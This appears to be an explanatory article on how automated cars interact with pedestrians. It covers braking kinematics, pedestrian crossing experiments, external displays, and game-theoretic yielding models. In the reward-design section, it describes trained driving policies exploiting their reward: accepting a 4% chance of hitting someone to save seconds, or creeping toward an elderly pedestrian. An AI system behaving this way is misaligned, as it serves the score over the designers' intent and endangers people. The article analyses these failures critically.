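# Socially acceptable driving around pedestrians: testing automated cars with simulated people and writing rewards for social norms

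## What happens when a pedestrian meets an automated car

An automated vehicle (AV) is a car that drives itself. In towns it shares the road with pedestrians, often without a traffic light to show who goes first. When a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing, one has to let the other through. Socially acceptable driving means avoiding collisions and also behaving in ways that the people around the car find predictable and considerate. Research on it combines traffic psychology and robotics. Researchers study how people cross roads, build computer models of those people, and use the models to test and adjust the driving software.

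### Six seconds at a zebra crossing

In this example, a car approaches an unsignalised zebra crossing (one without traffic lights) on a straight road at a steady 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s. A woman is walking towards the crossing and is 2 m from the kerb, with nobody else nearby. The middle of the car's lane is 2 m beyond the kerb. The layout and the car's speed come from a traffic simulation in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026). The woman's walking pace, 1.25 m/s, is an assumption to make the arithmetic easy.

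Timing starts when the car is 50 m from the point where its path crosses the pedestrian's. The car's time to arrival (TTA), its distance to the crossing point divided by its current speed, is then 6 s. If neither the car nor the pedestrian changes anything, the encounter proceeds as follows.

| Seconds elapsed | Car's distance | TTA | The woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 m | 6 s | 2 m short of the kerb |
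| 1 | 41.7 m | 5 s | 0.75 m short of the kerb |
| 2 | 33.3 m | 4 s | 0.5 m into the road |
| 3 | 25.0 m | 3 s | 0.25 m short of the middle of the lane |
| 4 | 16.7 m | 2 s | 1 m past the middle of the lane |
| 5 | 8.3 m | 1 s | 2.25 m past the middle of the lane |
| 6 | 0 m | 0 s | 3.5 m past the middle of the lane |

She reaches the kerb after 1.6 s, with the car 37 m away, and there she has a choice. She can cross ahead of the car, which researchers call gap acceptance, or she can let it go by. The simulated pedestrians that Wang and colleagues used accepted about 10% of gaps when the car started at a TTA of 6 s and nearly all of them at 18 s. (Those pedestrians started from a standstill 2 m back from the kerb and waited at the kerb before crossing, so the percentages do not compare directly with studies in which people decide at the roadside.)

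If the pedestrian walks straight on, she is in the middle of the lane at 3.2 s and the car gets there at 6 s. The 2.8 s gap is the post-encroachment time (PET), the interval between one party leaving the point where the paths cross and the other reaching it. If she first stops at the kerb for two seconds to look, the PET drops to 0.8 s. Wang and colleagues treat anything under 1.5 s as unsafe, so her pause turns an easy crossing into a near miss even though the car does nothing different.

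The car, too, can hold its speed and pass first, or it can yield by slowing or stopping so that she passes first. How hard it must brake to stop depends on when it starts. If it starts braking as she reaches the kerb, it can stop 3 m short of her path in 8 s, decelerating at only about 1 m/s². If it holds 30 km/h until it is 17 m away, four seconds into the encounter, it can still stop in the same place at 2.5 m/s², the level above which Wang and colleagues count braking as abrupt. One second later, the same stop takes 6.5 m/s², which is emergency braking.

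All three cars stop, but the woman at the kerb sees only the first one slowing. Pedestrians take a car's braking as a sign of what it will do next, so she may well stay where she is for the other two. Braking also changes the TTA, which is calculated from the car's current speed. Two seconds into the gentle stop, the car is 22 m away and moving at 6.3 m/s, so its TTA is 3.5 s. If it had kept its speed, its TTA would have been 2.4 s. A reported TTA is therefore of little use without the moment at which it was measured.

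### Safe, lawful and socially acceptable

Three separate standards apply to the car in this encounter. It is safe if there is no collision or near miss, which PET roughly measures. It is lawful if it obeys the local traffic code. It is socially acceptable if the people around it find it predictable and considerate, neither pushy nor obstructive. Acceptability depends on social norms, the shared and mostly unwritten expectations that people uphold by approving or disapproving of one another. The three standards usually agree, but a car can meet one and fail another.

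A car can be safe and still drive in a way that people would dislike. Wang and colleagues adjusted the distance at which a simulated car starts an emergency stop, using a deliberately difficult model pedestrian that dashes out, freezes in the middle of the road or turns back. They then ran the adjusted car against 100 more lifelike simulated pedestrians. Its smallest PET was 1.62 s, so it passed on safety in every encounter. But it braked too early, and braked abruptly in 38% of the encounters, compared with 17% for the same car adjusted on risky encounters with lifelike pedestrians. The researchers measured comfort and delay but did not ask anyone's opinion, so whether a real person at the kerb would mind is partly a guess. The delay averaged only a quarter of a second, so the abrupt braking is the better reason to think that people in and around such a car would dislike it.

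A car can obey the law and still have a near miss with a pedestrian, because the duty to give way can arise too late to act on. Traffic codes differ, but suppose one requires drivers to give way only to people who have already stepped onto the crossing. A man stands at the kerb looking at his phone. The car approaches at 30 km/h, within the limit, and is 4 m from the crossing point when he steps off. It will arrive in half a second, which is too little time for any driver to give way. The car passes in front of him with a PET of about 1.1 s, and rather less once its length is included. This is a near miss by the 1.5 s threshold, although the car has broken no rule. The car could have avoided it by slowing earlier for a distracted man near the kerb, which this code does not require.

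Driving can be lawful without being socially acceptable. For example, a car might stop properly for an old man with a stick, then creep forward half a metre at a time while he is still in front of it. Under the same code, the car has given way. The risk is small because the car can stop almost at once at that speed, but most people watching would still call it bullying.

### Robotaxis on the street in late 2026

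Pedestrians now routinely encounter automated cars in a number of American cities. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was operating in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It had about 4,000 cars that month and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Data from California's Public Utilities Commission show 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September alone, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). When it announced a funding round, Waymo (2026) reported 15 million rides across all its cities in 2025, or about 41,000 a day.

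In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars had entered construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). For now, the service therefore runs on ordinary streets, where its cars encounter pedestrians.

Waymo's safety record with pedestrians looks strong. The company's own analysis, which covers five metropolitan areas and more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, puts injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians at 93% below its benchmark for human drivers. Even if the figure is accurate, it covers only safety, one of the three standards, because a crash count leaves out people who gave up waiting for the car to move or stop, or who jumped back onto the kerb. *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) describes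 other kinds of complaint, including sudden stops that some passengers have experienced.

### Finding out how people respond

To make an automated car acceptable as well as safe, developers have to find out how people respond to it without endangering them, and specify what counts as good behaviour for the car.

Wang and colleagues give the standard objections to testing automated cars around pedestrians on real roads: it is slow and expensive, and it is hazardous in the rare, close encounters that a tester most needs to see. For example, learning what happens when a hesitant pedestrian meets a car that brakes late would require repeatedly putting a real person in front of such a car, ideally for a few hundred trials.

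A simulation replaces the street with a computer model, which updates the position of everything in the scene a fraction of a second at a time. The simulated car can run real driving software, which receives artificial sensor readings and returns steering and braking commands. The pedestrian is also a model, so a tester can safely repeat the same six seconds many times, varying the car's time to arrival (TTA) or the person's walking speed.

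How much the tester learns depends on how the simulated pedestrian responds when the car behaves differently. The easiest method is to replay a recording of a real person. Suppose a woman in the recording stepped off the kerb because the driver was slowing down. If a new car replaces the driver's and does not slow, she still steps off and walks into its path. If the new car stops early to let her cross, she still waits at the kerb for as long as she did in the recording. In closed-loop simulation, the pedestrian and the car react to each other, so a change in the car's braking changes what the pedestrian does, which in turn changes what the car has to deal with.

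A pedestrian crossing the road and an approaching driver adapt to each other. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) note that their earlier pedestrian models faced a car on a preprogrammed course, which ruled out mutual adaptation. They then modelled both pedestrian and driver, using recordings from a real unsignalised crossing. Simulated pedestrians that react to the car introduce a new problem, because they are only as realistic as the model behind them, whereas a replayed recording at least shows what a person did. A car that interacts well with a poor model may therefore still behave badly around people.

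### Telling the car what counts as good behaviour

In machine learning, a policy is the rule that turns what an agent observes into what it does. It is now usually a neural network, a large formula whose settings come from training. In the simplest version of the 2025 model by Wang and colleagues, the car and the pedestrian each have a policy that takes in the position and speed of both. The car's policy returns an acceleration, and the pedestrian's returns a walking speed and a direction.

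Such a policy is learned through reinforcement learning (RL) rather than written by hand. It starts out acting more or less at random, a program scores what happens, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After many repetitions, the policy scores about as high as it can find a way to. An untrained policy would constantly hit pedestrians, so at least the early training has to take place in a simulator. The score is called the reward, and the formula that computes it is the reward function. The designer uses this function to define good driving, but training reinforces whatever the formula rewards, even if the designer intended something else.

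A toy example shows how much rides on the numbers. Suppose the designer deducts 1 point for every second of delay and 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, and that yielding to the woman at the crossing would take four seconds. Yielding then costs 4 points. Driving on costs nothing if she stays put and 100 points if the car hits her, which on average comes to 100 times the probability $p$ of hitting her. The policy with the best average score drives on whenever

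$$100\,p < 4,$$

that is, whenever the chance of hitting her is below 4%. No designer would knowingly accept a one-in-25 risk of running somebody over to save four seconds, but that is what the two numbers say when put together.

A larger penalty is the natural fix, but it can make the car too cautious. At 100,000 points, the threshold falls to 0.004%, or one in 25,000. The man on the pavement with his phone will probably stay there, but no sensor or prediction can establish that with enough certainty, so the best-scoring policy stops for him and for anyone else standing near a kerb. A penalty between the two may produce sensible behaviour at this crossing, with these people and at this speed, but it may not do so at the next crossing.

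Neither version of the reward includes a term for creeping toward an old man with a stick. If the car saves half a second by creeping and touches nobody, the policy gains half a point, so a well-trained policy will creep every time. The designer can add a deduction for creeping, but must first define it using distances and speeds that the program can compute, and then decide how many seconds of delay each deduction should equal.

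## How pedestrians read a slowing car

A designer who wants to deduct points for late braking or creeping first has to know how pedestrians at the kerb interpret them. Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023), in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions*, review studies in which people sought eye contact to be sure the driver had seen them, and others in which they relied mainly on how the car moved. Researchers call that movement an implicit signal because the car has to slow down anyway, and other people can read the slowing. A nod or a flash of the headlights is an explicit signal, which carries a message without changing the car's motion. Pedestrians can't get eye contact or a nod from a car with no driver, but they can still read its movement.

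### Early crossers and late crossers

Tian and colleagues tested 30 adults, one at a time, in a room at the University of Leeds whose walls and floor are projection screens. Each person walked across a virtual one-lane road in front of a driverless car. The car appeared at 25, 40 or 55 km/h with a TTA of 3 or 6 s. It then kept its speed, braked evenly from the start, or kept its speed for a while (1.5 s at the short TTA, 3.4 s at the long one) before braking more than twice as hard. Whenever it stopped, it did so 2.5 m from the pedestrian. Each person faced all 18 combinations of speed, TTA and car behaviour twice, for a total of 1,080 trials.

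Everyone crossed in front of the yielding car, either early or late. With a TTA of 6 s, people set off almost at once in between half and three quarters of the trials, before the car was clearly braking. In the rest, they waited until it had stopped or was about to. The early crossers were not responding to the braking. At 25 km/h, people crossed early in 31 of 60 trials when the car was already braking, in 31 when it was going to brake later, and in 32 when it was not going to brake at all. (The counts differed more at higher speeds, but not statistically significantly.) These people were accepting a gap, and would have crossed even if the car had never slowed. With a TTA of 3 s, almost nobody crossed early. In *Interacting with Yielding Vehicles*, Tian, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe the same two peaks in crossing times, with few people crossing in between, and criticise most existing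 models for assuming gap acceptance alone.

Braking therefore matters mostly to people who did not cross at the first chance. In the 2023 experiment, these late crossers set off with the car about 0.8 m farther away if it had braked early. If it had braked late, they tended to wait until it stopped completely. They also set off slightly sooner in front of a slower car, but the fitted effect is only about 2 cm per km/h, or 0.6 m between the slowest car and the fastest. Speed had the opposite effect on early crossers, so the common summary that people cross earlier when the car approaches slowly holds only for late crossers.

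In a second task, the same people watched clips of the approaches and said whether the car was stopping or passing. They recognised yielding better when the car braked early, even though the late braking was much harder. More worryingly, they often mistook a slow car for a yielding one. At the start of an approach at a steady 25 km/h, nearly 90% said the car was stopping for them when it was 6 s away, and 65% did when it was 3 s away. An automated car that is looking for somewhere to drop off its passenger may therefore look, to most people at the kerb, as if it is giving way.

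### The same gap in front of a faster car

High speed also misleads pedestrians. *Explaining unsafe pedestrian road crossing behaviours using a Psychophysics-based gap acceptance model* (Tian, Markkula and colleagues, 2022) analysed 4,270 trials from 60 people aged 19 to 34 in the same Leeds room. Two cars passed at the same steady speed without yielding, and the participant could cross between them or wait. The table gives the percentage who crossed.

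| Time gap | 25 mph (40 km/h) | 30 mph (48 km/h) | 35 mph (56 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4.2 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| 3 s | 23.6 | 26.1 | 27.7 |
| 4 s | 44.7 | 48.3 | 58.8 |
| 5 s | 69.4 | 75.4 | 82.9 |

More people crossed in a 4 s gap when the cars were faster, although they had the same time to cross. They did not walk faster to compensate. In the 5 s gaps, the average time to spare on reaching the far pavement fell from 1.21 s at the lowest speed to 1.10 s at the highest. This reduction is small, but more people were also crossing, and a faster car does more harm if it hits somebody.

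One explanation is that people judge by distance, since a faster car with the same time gap is farther off. The data do not fit that well. At 35 mph a 3 s gap is 46.9 m long and 27.7% accepted it; at 25 mph a 4 s gap is 44.7 m long and 44.7% accepted it. Tian and colleagues point instead to looming, the rate at which the car's image grows on the retina. Seen from straight ahead, a car of width $w$ at distance $Z$ fills an angle of roughly $w/Z$. If it approaches at speed $v$ with a time gap $T$, so that $Z = vT$, the angle grows at

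$$\dot\theta \approx \frac{wv}{Z^2} = \frac{w}{vT^2}.$$

For the same time gap, a faster car looms less. With a 4 s gap and a car 1.95 m wide, the looming rate is about 0.011 radians per second at 25 mph and 0.008 at 35 mph. A model that used only looming, calculated for a person standing to one side, fitted the decisions better than one that used speed and time gap as separate inputs.

Whether this is an error is debatable. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, think it may be the best policy for someone whose eyes measure distance imprecisely. Either way, the car's designer faces the same problem, because more people step into the road with less time to spare when a car approaches faster.

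### Stopping farther back

People also seem to start sooner when the car stops farther from them, but the evidence is weaker than some citations suggest. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) is among the papers that cite the 2023 Leeds experiment for this effect, although the car in that experiment always stopped at 2.5 m. The direct comparison comes from the data in the 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues. Twenty people wearing virtual-reality headsets each saw 14 approaches to a zebra crossing and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. In some approaches, a car travelling at 50 km/h stopped either 4 m or 8 m away.

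At an initial TTA of 2.3 s, people pressed statistically significantly sooner when the car stopped 8 m away. At 4.6 s, late crossers also tended to press sooner for the 8 m stop, but the difference was not significant. Speed had the double effect described above. People moved sooner for the slower car at 2.3 s and for the faster car at 6.9 s, while the two tendencies roughly cancelled out at 4.6 s.

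Stopping farther back from the same starting point also means braking harder and coming to rest sooner. From 2.3 s away, the car braked at 3.5 m/s² and came to rest after 4.0 s when it stopped at 4 m, compared with 4.1 m/s² and 3.4 s when it stopped at 8 m. Someone who simply waited for the car to stop would have pressed the button more than half a second earlier in the 8 m condition, without using the distance as a cue. The slower car, which stopped 4 m away, also came to rest after 3.4 s, so the speed effect at short range could have the same explanation. The 2026 model reproduces both effects, but it was compared with these same 20 people, so the match is not a second confirmation.

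None of this makes stopping farther back a bad idea. The geometry of braking gives a better reason for it than the experiment does.

### What it costs to brake late

A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking evenly at $a$ needs a distance $v^2/2a$ to stop. To stop a further $s$ metres short of the crossing, it must begin braking at

$$D = \frac{v^2}{2a} + s.$$

A car travelling at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) and braking at 2.5 m/s² takes 13.9 m and 3.3 s to stop. It must start braking 17.9 m from the crossing to stop 4 m short of it, and 21.9 m away to stop 8 m short. The next table gives the deceleration needed for each distance at which braking starts.

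| Braking starts | TTA at that moment | Needed to stop 4 m short | Needed to stop 8 m short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m away | 3.6 s | 1.3 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| 25 m | 3.0 s | 1.7 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| 21.9 m | 2.6 s | 1.9 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 17.9 m | 2.1 s | 2.5 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| 15 m | 1.8 s | 3.2 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| 12 m | 1.4 s | 4.3 m/s² | 8.7 m/s² |

The 2.5 m/s² threshold for abrupt braking, also used in the zebra-crossing example, is a convention about comfort and is well below what the brakes can do. In experiments, yielding cars have braked both more gently and harder than this. *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) used data from a study whose cars braked at 2.3 m/s², while the late-braking cars in the 2023 experiment had to brake at 1.6 to 5.7 m/s².

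The force rises steeply at the end. At this speed, the car travels 4.2 m during a half-second software delay, slightly more than the difference between the 8 m stop and the 4 m stop. Higher speed adds even more distance, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. From 50 km/h, the same comfortable braking takes 38.6 m, so the car must start braking 46.6 m away to stop 8 m short.

The cost in legibility takes a little more working. The eye can pick up an approaching car's TTA fairly directly, from the size of the image divided by the rate at which it grows. Psychologists write this quantity as $\tau$, and what gives braking away is its rate of change, $\dot\tau$. For a car at distance $Z$,

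$$\tau = \frac{Z}{v}, \qquad \dot\tau = -1 + \frac{aZ}{v^2}.$$

At a steady speed $\dot\tau$ is −1, since every second that passes takes a second off the TTA. If the car is braking evenly to stop $s$ metres short of the observer, then $v^2 = 2a(Z-s)$, and

$$\dot\tau = -1 + \frac{Z}{2(Z-s)}.$$

The braking rate has dropped out. By this measure, two cars 12 m away and heading for the same stopping point look alike, even if one is braking twice as hard as the other. Late, hard braking buys no extra clarity, and it leaves the pedestrian less time to notice. (The formula puts the observer in the car's path; for somebody at the kerb it is an approximation.)

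A car signals that it is yielding more clearly if it aims to stop farther back. Tian and colleagues treated clips in which $\dot\tau$ stayed below −0.36 as showing little or no sign of braking. A car heading for a stop 4 m short rises above that value about 18 m away. One heading for a stop 8 m short does so at 37 m, provided it is already braking by then. Braking firmly at first and easing off later also raises $\dot\tau$ while the car is still some distance away. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) measures how strongly the car has signalled by the highest value of $\dot\tau$ during its approach. Its planner chooses strong cues in fairly small, ambiguous gaps and none in very large ones, where the pedestrian would probably cross anyway.

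### Displays and lights

An external display, or external human-machine interface (eHMI), is a light, text or symbol on the outside of the car that conveys what it is doing or what the pedestrian should do. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) cites research in which some pedestrians began looking at the windscreen when the car was about 25 m away. At 30 km/h, a car that brakes at the comfort limit to stop 4 m short travels another 7 m before it starts braking. For most of a second, the pedestrian sees no driver and no change in the car's motion. A lamp could signal the car's intention during that time. Braking from 25 m could also do this, and requires a deceleration of only 1.7 m/s². The same paper reports that displays help particularly when the car is slow or its intention is hard to make out.

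A display might also convey something that braking cannot, such as how certain the software is that the person wants to cross. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) describes a virtual-reality experiment that conveyed high and low confidence in explicit and implicit ways. The car started braking 35 m away and stopped every time. This isolates the effect of the display but leaves out the dangerous case, in which someone trusts a confident display on a car that does not stop.

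*Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) cites one argument against external displays, which is that removing the driver leaves no social void for them to fill. Its baseline for judging displays is the car's own motion: slowing, stopping, and rocking back slightly as it comes to rest. Tian and colleagues review earlier work that also supports this argument. In that work, sensible braking was enough for people to interact safely with automated cars, and the effect of a display depended on the car's deceleration and distance.

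There is also evidence that displays can do harm when more than one car is involved. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people cross a virtual four-lane street while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The cars had no display, a message about the car ("Braking", "Driving"), or an instruction to the pedestrian ("Walk", "Stop"). Displays made crossing take more mental effort and drew people's eyes away. They misled people mainly when a car in another lane was yielding and its display showed this, while the car that posed the danger was not yielding. A "Walk" display applies only to that car's lane, but the pedestrian has to cross all four. Messages about the car distracted people more, but instructions led to more misjudgements.

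The participants were all aged 20 to 28, and 35 of the 45 worked or did research in transport, so the size of these effects among ordinary pedestrians is unknown. The conflict between lanes does not depend on who the pedestrian is, though, and better lettering seems unlikely to remove it.

A fair test of a display must measure what it adds to braking that is already clear. *Learning to interpret novel eHMI* compares a new display with flashing headlights, a yielding signal people already know, and examines how quickly they learn the new one. In the study behind the 2024 model, by contrast, the researchers told participants beforehand that a cyan light around the windscreen meant the car was yielding, an explanation that pedestrians on the street don't get. On present evidence, a display can supplement good braking, with the strongest case for it on a single lane at low speed, but it does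 little to make up for braking that starts too late. A yielding light also doesn't help pedestrians interpret a slow car that is not yielding, unless they know what the light's absence means.

### What the designer has to fix

The onset of braking comes first because it limits everything after it. To stop comfortably from 30 km/h, the car must start braking at least 17.9 m or 21.9 m from the crossing, depending on the stopping point, plus 8.3 m for every second the software takes to decide. If it starts too late, it brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² and people stay on the kerb until it stops. If it starts too early, it slows for people who had already accepted the gap and would have crossed before it arrived.

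Braking at 1 m/s² is comfortable and visible for a long time, but the car takes 8.3 s to stop from 30 km/h, and many late crossers will wait for most of that. If the car instead held its speed from the same starting point, 38.7 m out, and then braked at 2.5 m/s², it would stop 2.5 s sooner. Braking moderately firmly at first and easing off later is a reasonable compromise, though none of these experiments tested it on people. Someone who steps forward, stops and steps back has probably seen the car brake and then ease off. If people walk out in front of a car that was never going to yield, they are mistaking its ordinary speed near the crossing for braking, and the software should either slow the car properly or hold a steadier speed farther out.

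There is some human data for stopping distances of 4 m and 8 m. If the car stops too close, people wait until it is completely still before crossing, or veer away from its bonnet as they cross. Stopping too far away is harder to recognise, since the headset experiment tested nothing beyond 8 m. The likely sign is that the pedestrian looks around for some other reason why the car has stopped.

To judge when to move off, a stopped car needs to track time as well as detect pedestrians. In the 2022 experiment, young adults took about 3.5 s to cross a single 3.5 m lane when they had a 5 s gap, and older people will need longer. A late crosser may not set out until the car has stopped, so if the car starts to roll 2 s later, she will still be in front of it. If she breaks into a run or turns back, the car moved too soon. A car that is still stopped after she has reached the far pavement has waited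 too long, and some pedestrians will learn to exploit a car that always waits.

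## How readily the car should give way

A car that always gives way is the easiest to specify, because its designer doesn't need to estimate what pedestrians intend, and nobody can accuse the car of forcing its way through. But it may make no progress. Engineers call this the freezing robot problem, a name they use for two different faults. Sometimes the planning software finds no path that it rates as safe, even among people who would let the car through. Sometimes people learn that the car will stop, so they walk out in front of it whenever they like.

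### When no path looks safe

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a problem for robots moving through crowds. Once a scene becomes complex enough, the software rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

This could happen to a car. Suppose 20 people are standing near a crossing, and the software gives each a 2% chance of stepping into the car's path in the next few seconds. The chance that at least one of them does is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%. A sensible designer would not let the car drive on at those odds, so it would wait for as long as the 20 people stood there.

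Better prediction of each person's path would help in this example, but Trautman and Krause found that uncertainty about each person has little to do with freezing. In a dense crowd, a robot that knew exactly where everyone was about to walk could still find no gap wide enough for it. People get through such crowds because others shift a little to let them by. Software that predicts each person's path as though the robot were not there leaves this out. The remedy is to predict the robot's and the people's movements together, including the room they make for each other. Trautman, Ma and colleagues argue for this approach in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, based on 488 runs among real people. Similarly, a car at a crossing would predict that most people near the kerb will see it coming and hold back.

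They may stop holding back, though, once they are sure that the car will stop.

### When people know the car will stop

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analysed this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. A driver will usually brake for a person who steps out, but the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone, so most people wait. With a car that certainly stops, they have much less reason to. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university at the time, the model suggests that pedestrians will be able to act with impunity. City neighbourhoods may then come to favour people on foot, and fewer people may want automated cars because they are so slow in town. In a blog post, Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, imagined Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown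 Phoenix gridlocked in 2050. (Somebody who walks everywhere might find parts of this rather attractive.)

The argument depends on pedestrians knowing which cars are automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's own caveat that a slow roll-out would leave them unsure. This caveat matters less for a robotaxi with conspicuous sensors on its roof.

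There is some evidence that pedestrians learn to take advantage of vehicles that always give way. *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle* (Camara, Dickinson and Fox, 2021) describes trials in European cities in which automated minibuses stopped for anyone who stepped in front of them. After a few days, some pedestrians apparently began stepping out on purpose, about once every three hours. Interruptions at that rate are a nuisance but fall far short of causing gridlock.

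### The Sequential Chicken model

If the problem is that the car is certain to stop, it could in principle be made slightly less certain to. Fox, Camara and colleagues proposed the Sequential Chicken model in 2018 to work out how much less. In ordinary Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each decides once whether to swerve. In the sequential version, a pedestrian and a car approach the point where their paths cross, and each decides repeatedly whether to give way. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes the model as follows.

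1. Each path consists of squares, numbered by their distance from the crossing point, and time consists of turns.
2. On every turn, both players choose at the same moment. SLOW moves a player one square and FAST moves it two. Nobody can stop, swerve or signal.
3. If both players are in their last two squares (0 or 1) at the same time, both pay a crash penalty, $U_{crash}$. Otherwise, each pays only for the time it takes to get through.
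4. The model counts everything in seconds, so $U_{crash}$ is the amount of time a player would give up to avoid a crash.

The solution works backwards from the crossing point. If the car is $y$ squares away and the pedestrian $x$, the value of their position is

$$v_{y,x} = v\begin{pmatrix} v_{y-1,\,x-1} & v_{y-1,\,x-2} \\ v_{y-2,\,x-1} & v_{y-2,\,x-2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each of the four entries is the value of the position that one pair of choices leads to. The $v$ outside the brackets is the value each player can expect at the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own.

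The last decision that matters comes when both players are three squares away. If both go fast, they are in the crash squares on the next turn. If both go slow, they are two squares away, and every move from there puts them both in the crash squares. They avoid a crash only if one goes fast and the other goes slow. Since they are equals with no way to signal, the best each can do is choose at random with nearly even odds. Farther out, each player yields with a lower probability, which rises towards one half as they approach. As soon as one goes slow while the other goes fast, the tie is broken and both go fast from then on. The chance that a player has yielded by a given point rises towards 1 but never reaches it, and the small remaining chance that the player has not yielded makes the threat credible.

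A single decision with invented numbers gives a feel for the sizes involved. Suppose that yielding costs a pedestrian 5 s, and that she counts a collision as a loss of 10,000 s. If the car fails to yield with probability $p$, stepping out costs her $10{,}000\,p$ seconds on average. She is indifferent when

$$10{,}000\,p = 5, \qquad p = \frac{1}{2{,}000}.$$

The pedestrian does better by stepping out every time if the car holds its course less than once in 2,000 times, and by waiting if it does so more often. When the car has the same payoffs, the same calculation applies to her, so each yields 1,999 times in 2,000 and they mostly end up waiting for each other. The full model uses many rounds partly to break this deadlock.

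The car and the pedestrian would both fail to yield once in 4 million encounters. If each of California's roughly 51,000 daily driverless rides included one such encounter, a car would hit somebody about every 11 weeks because its designers had chosen to make it do so occasionally.

### Tests with people

In early tests, people played board games or walked over marked squares. They valued saving time above avoiding a collision, presumably because they were playing to win and a collision did them no harm. Camara and colleagues therefore moved the game into virtual reality, where an approaching car is more frightening. Staff and students at the University of Lincoln wore a headset and crossed a virtual road as they would in everyday life. The car started 40 m away at 30 km/h and could slow to 15 km/h but never stop. Nobody told the participants that the car was automated.

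In the first experiment, 11 people had 55 recorded encounters and crossed ahead of the car in only 6. The best fit put the value of a crash at −330 and the value of time at 0. The paper describes this as a crash mattering 330 times as much as saving one turn of 0.02 s, which would make a crash equivalent to only 6.6 s. But a time value of zero gives no exchange rate between seconds and crashes, and the model needs one. The paper also concedes that the data may not distinguish −330 from minus infinity. People hardly played Chicken, because they slowed soon after they saw the car.

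In two further experiments, nine and six people compared versions of the car with different settings and said which felt more natural. On average, they preferred a car that recalculated its speed about every 0.35 s. These preferences are rough, because the experimenter chose some settings by intuition and participants sometimes rejected settings they had approved several times before. The counts of who crossed first are more informative. People crossed first in 12 of 130 encounters with the car, and in 30 of 88 encounters in a park with a small vehicle that could slow to 4 km/h. The location and vehicle also differed, but Camara and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the lower speed, which seems right because few people are frightened by a vehicle moving at walking pace.

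Soni and Fox ran the first test with a physical automated vehicle, a small one-seater called OpenPodcar2. For safety, its firmware limited it to 0.2 m/s, far below walking speed, so the 27 participants had to slow down to match by placing one foot on each floor tile. Each participant made 20 crossings. Twice a second, the software checked whether the vehicle and the pedestrian were on course to arrive together, and if so, it used Sequential Chicken to choose between full and half speed. A person on board could stop the vehicle at once by releasing a switch. Under the instructions, a participant whose safety was at risk would count as "dead" and fail that crossing.

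The experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to make close contests more likely. This produced 572 usable moments of conflict, and pedestrians won 57% of them. The chance that a pedestrian had yielded rose from about zero at 4 m from the crossing point to almost 1 at the end. The model followed that curve closely except in the last metre, where it predicted yielding about half the time, although nearly everyone who got that far yielded.

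This fit is weaker evidence for the game theory than it looks. Many models would produce a rising curve, because a person who is going to yield has to do so before reaching the crossing point. Soni and Fox did not compare their model with another, and they say a better one may exist.

The best-fitting $U_{crash}$ was 3 s. Nobody would accept being hit by a car to save three seconds, and Soni and Fox would expect a figure in the millions for real traffic. But their participants knew the vehicle was very slow and that somebody could stop it. Three of them forced emergency stops and later said they had been testing the operator. The 3 s may also reflect the unpleasantness of a near miss more than the fear of a collision. The value describes this experiment, and a designer should not use it (or the −330) in a car that drives at 30 km/h.

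### Replacing the threat of a collision

Nobody should build a car that hits people on purpose, however rarely. Camara and Fox, in *Game Theory, Proxemics and Trust for Self-Driving Car Social Navigation*, also call this solution undesirable and unethical. They point out that their model's equations still work with a milder penalty if the car imposes it more often. They mention water jets and embarrassing horn blasts as ideas under debate, but prefer to have the car make pushy pedestrians uncomfortable by entering their personal space.

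The idea draws on Hall's theory of proxemics, which divides the space around a person into zones. The intimate zone extends to 0.45 m, the personal zone to 1.2 m and the social zone to 3.6 m. A stranger who comes too close makes people uncomfortable even without touching them, and a car could do the same.

In the invented example, if waiting takes 5 s, the car has to impose a penalty worth $U$ seconds in a fraction $5/U$ of encounters.

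| How much the pedestrian minds the penalty | How often the car must impose it |
|---|---|
| 10,000,000 s | 1 time in 2 million |
| 10,000 s | 1 time in 2,000 |
| 100 s | 1 time in 20 |
| 10 s | every second time |
| 3 s | every time is not enough |

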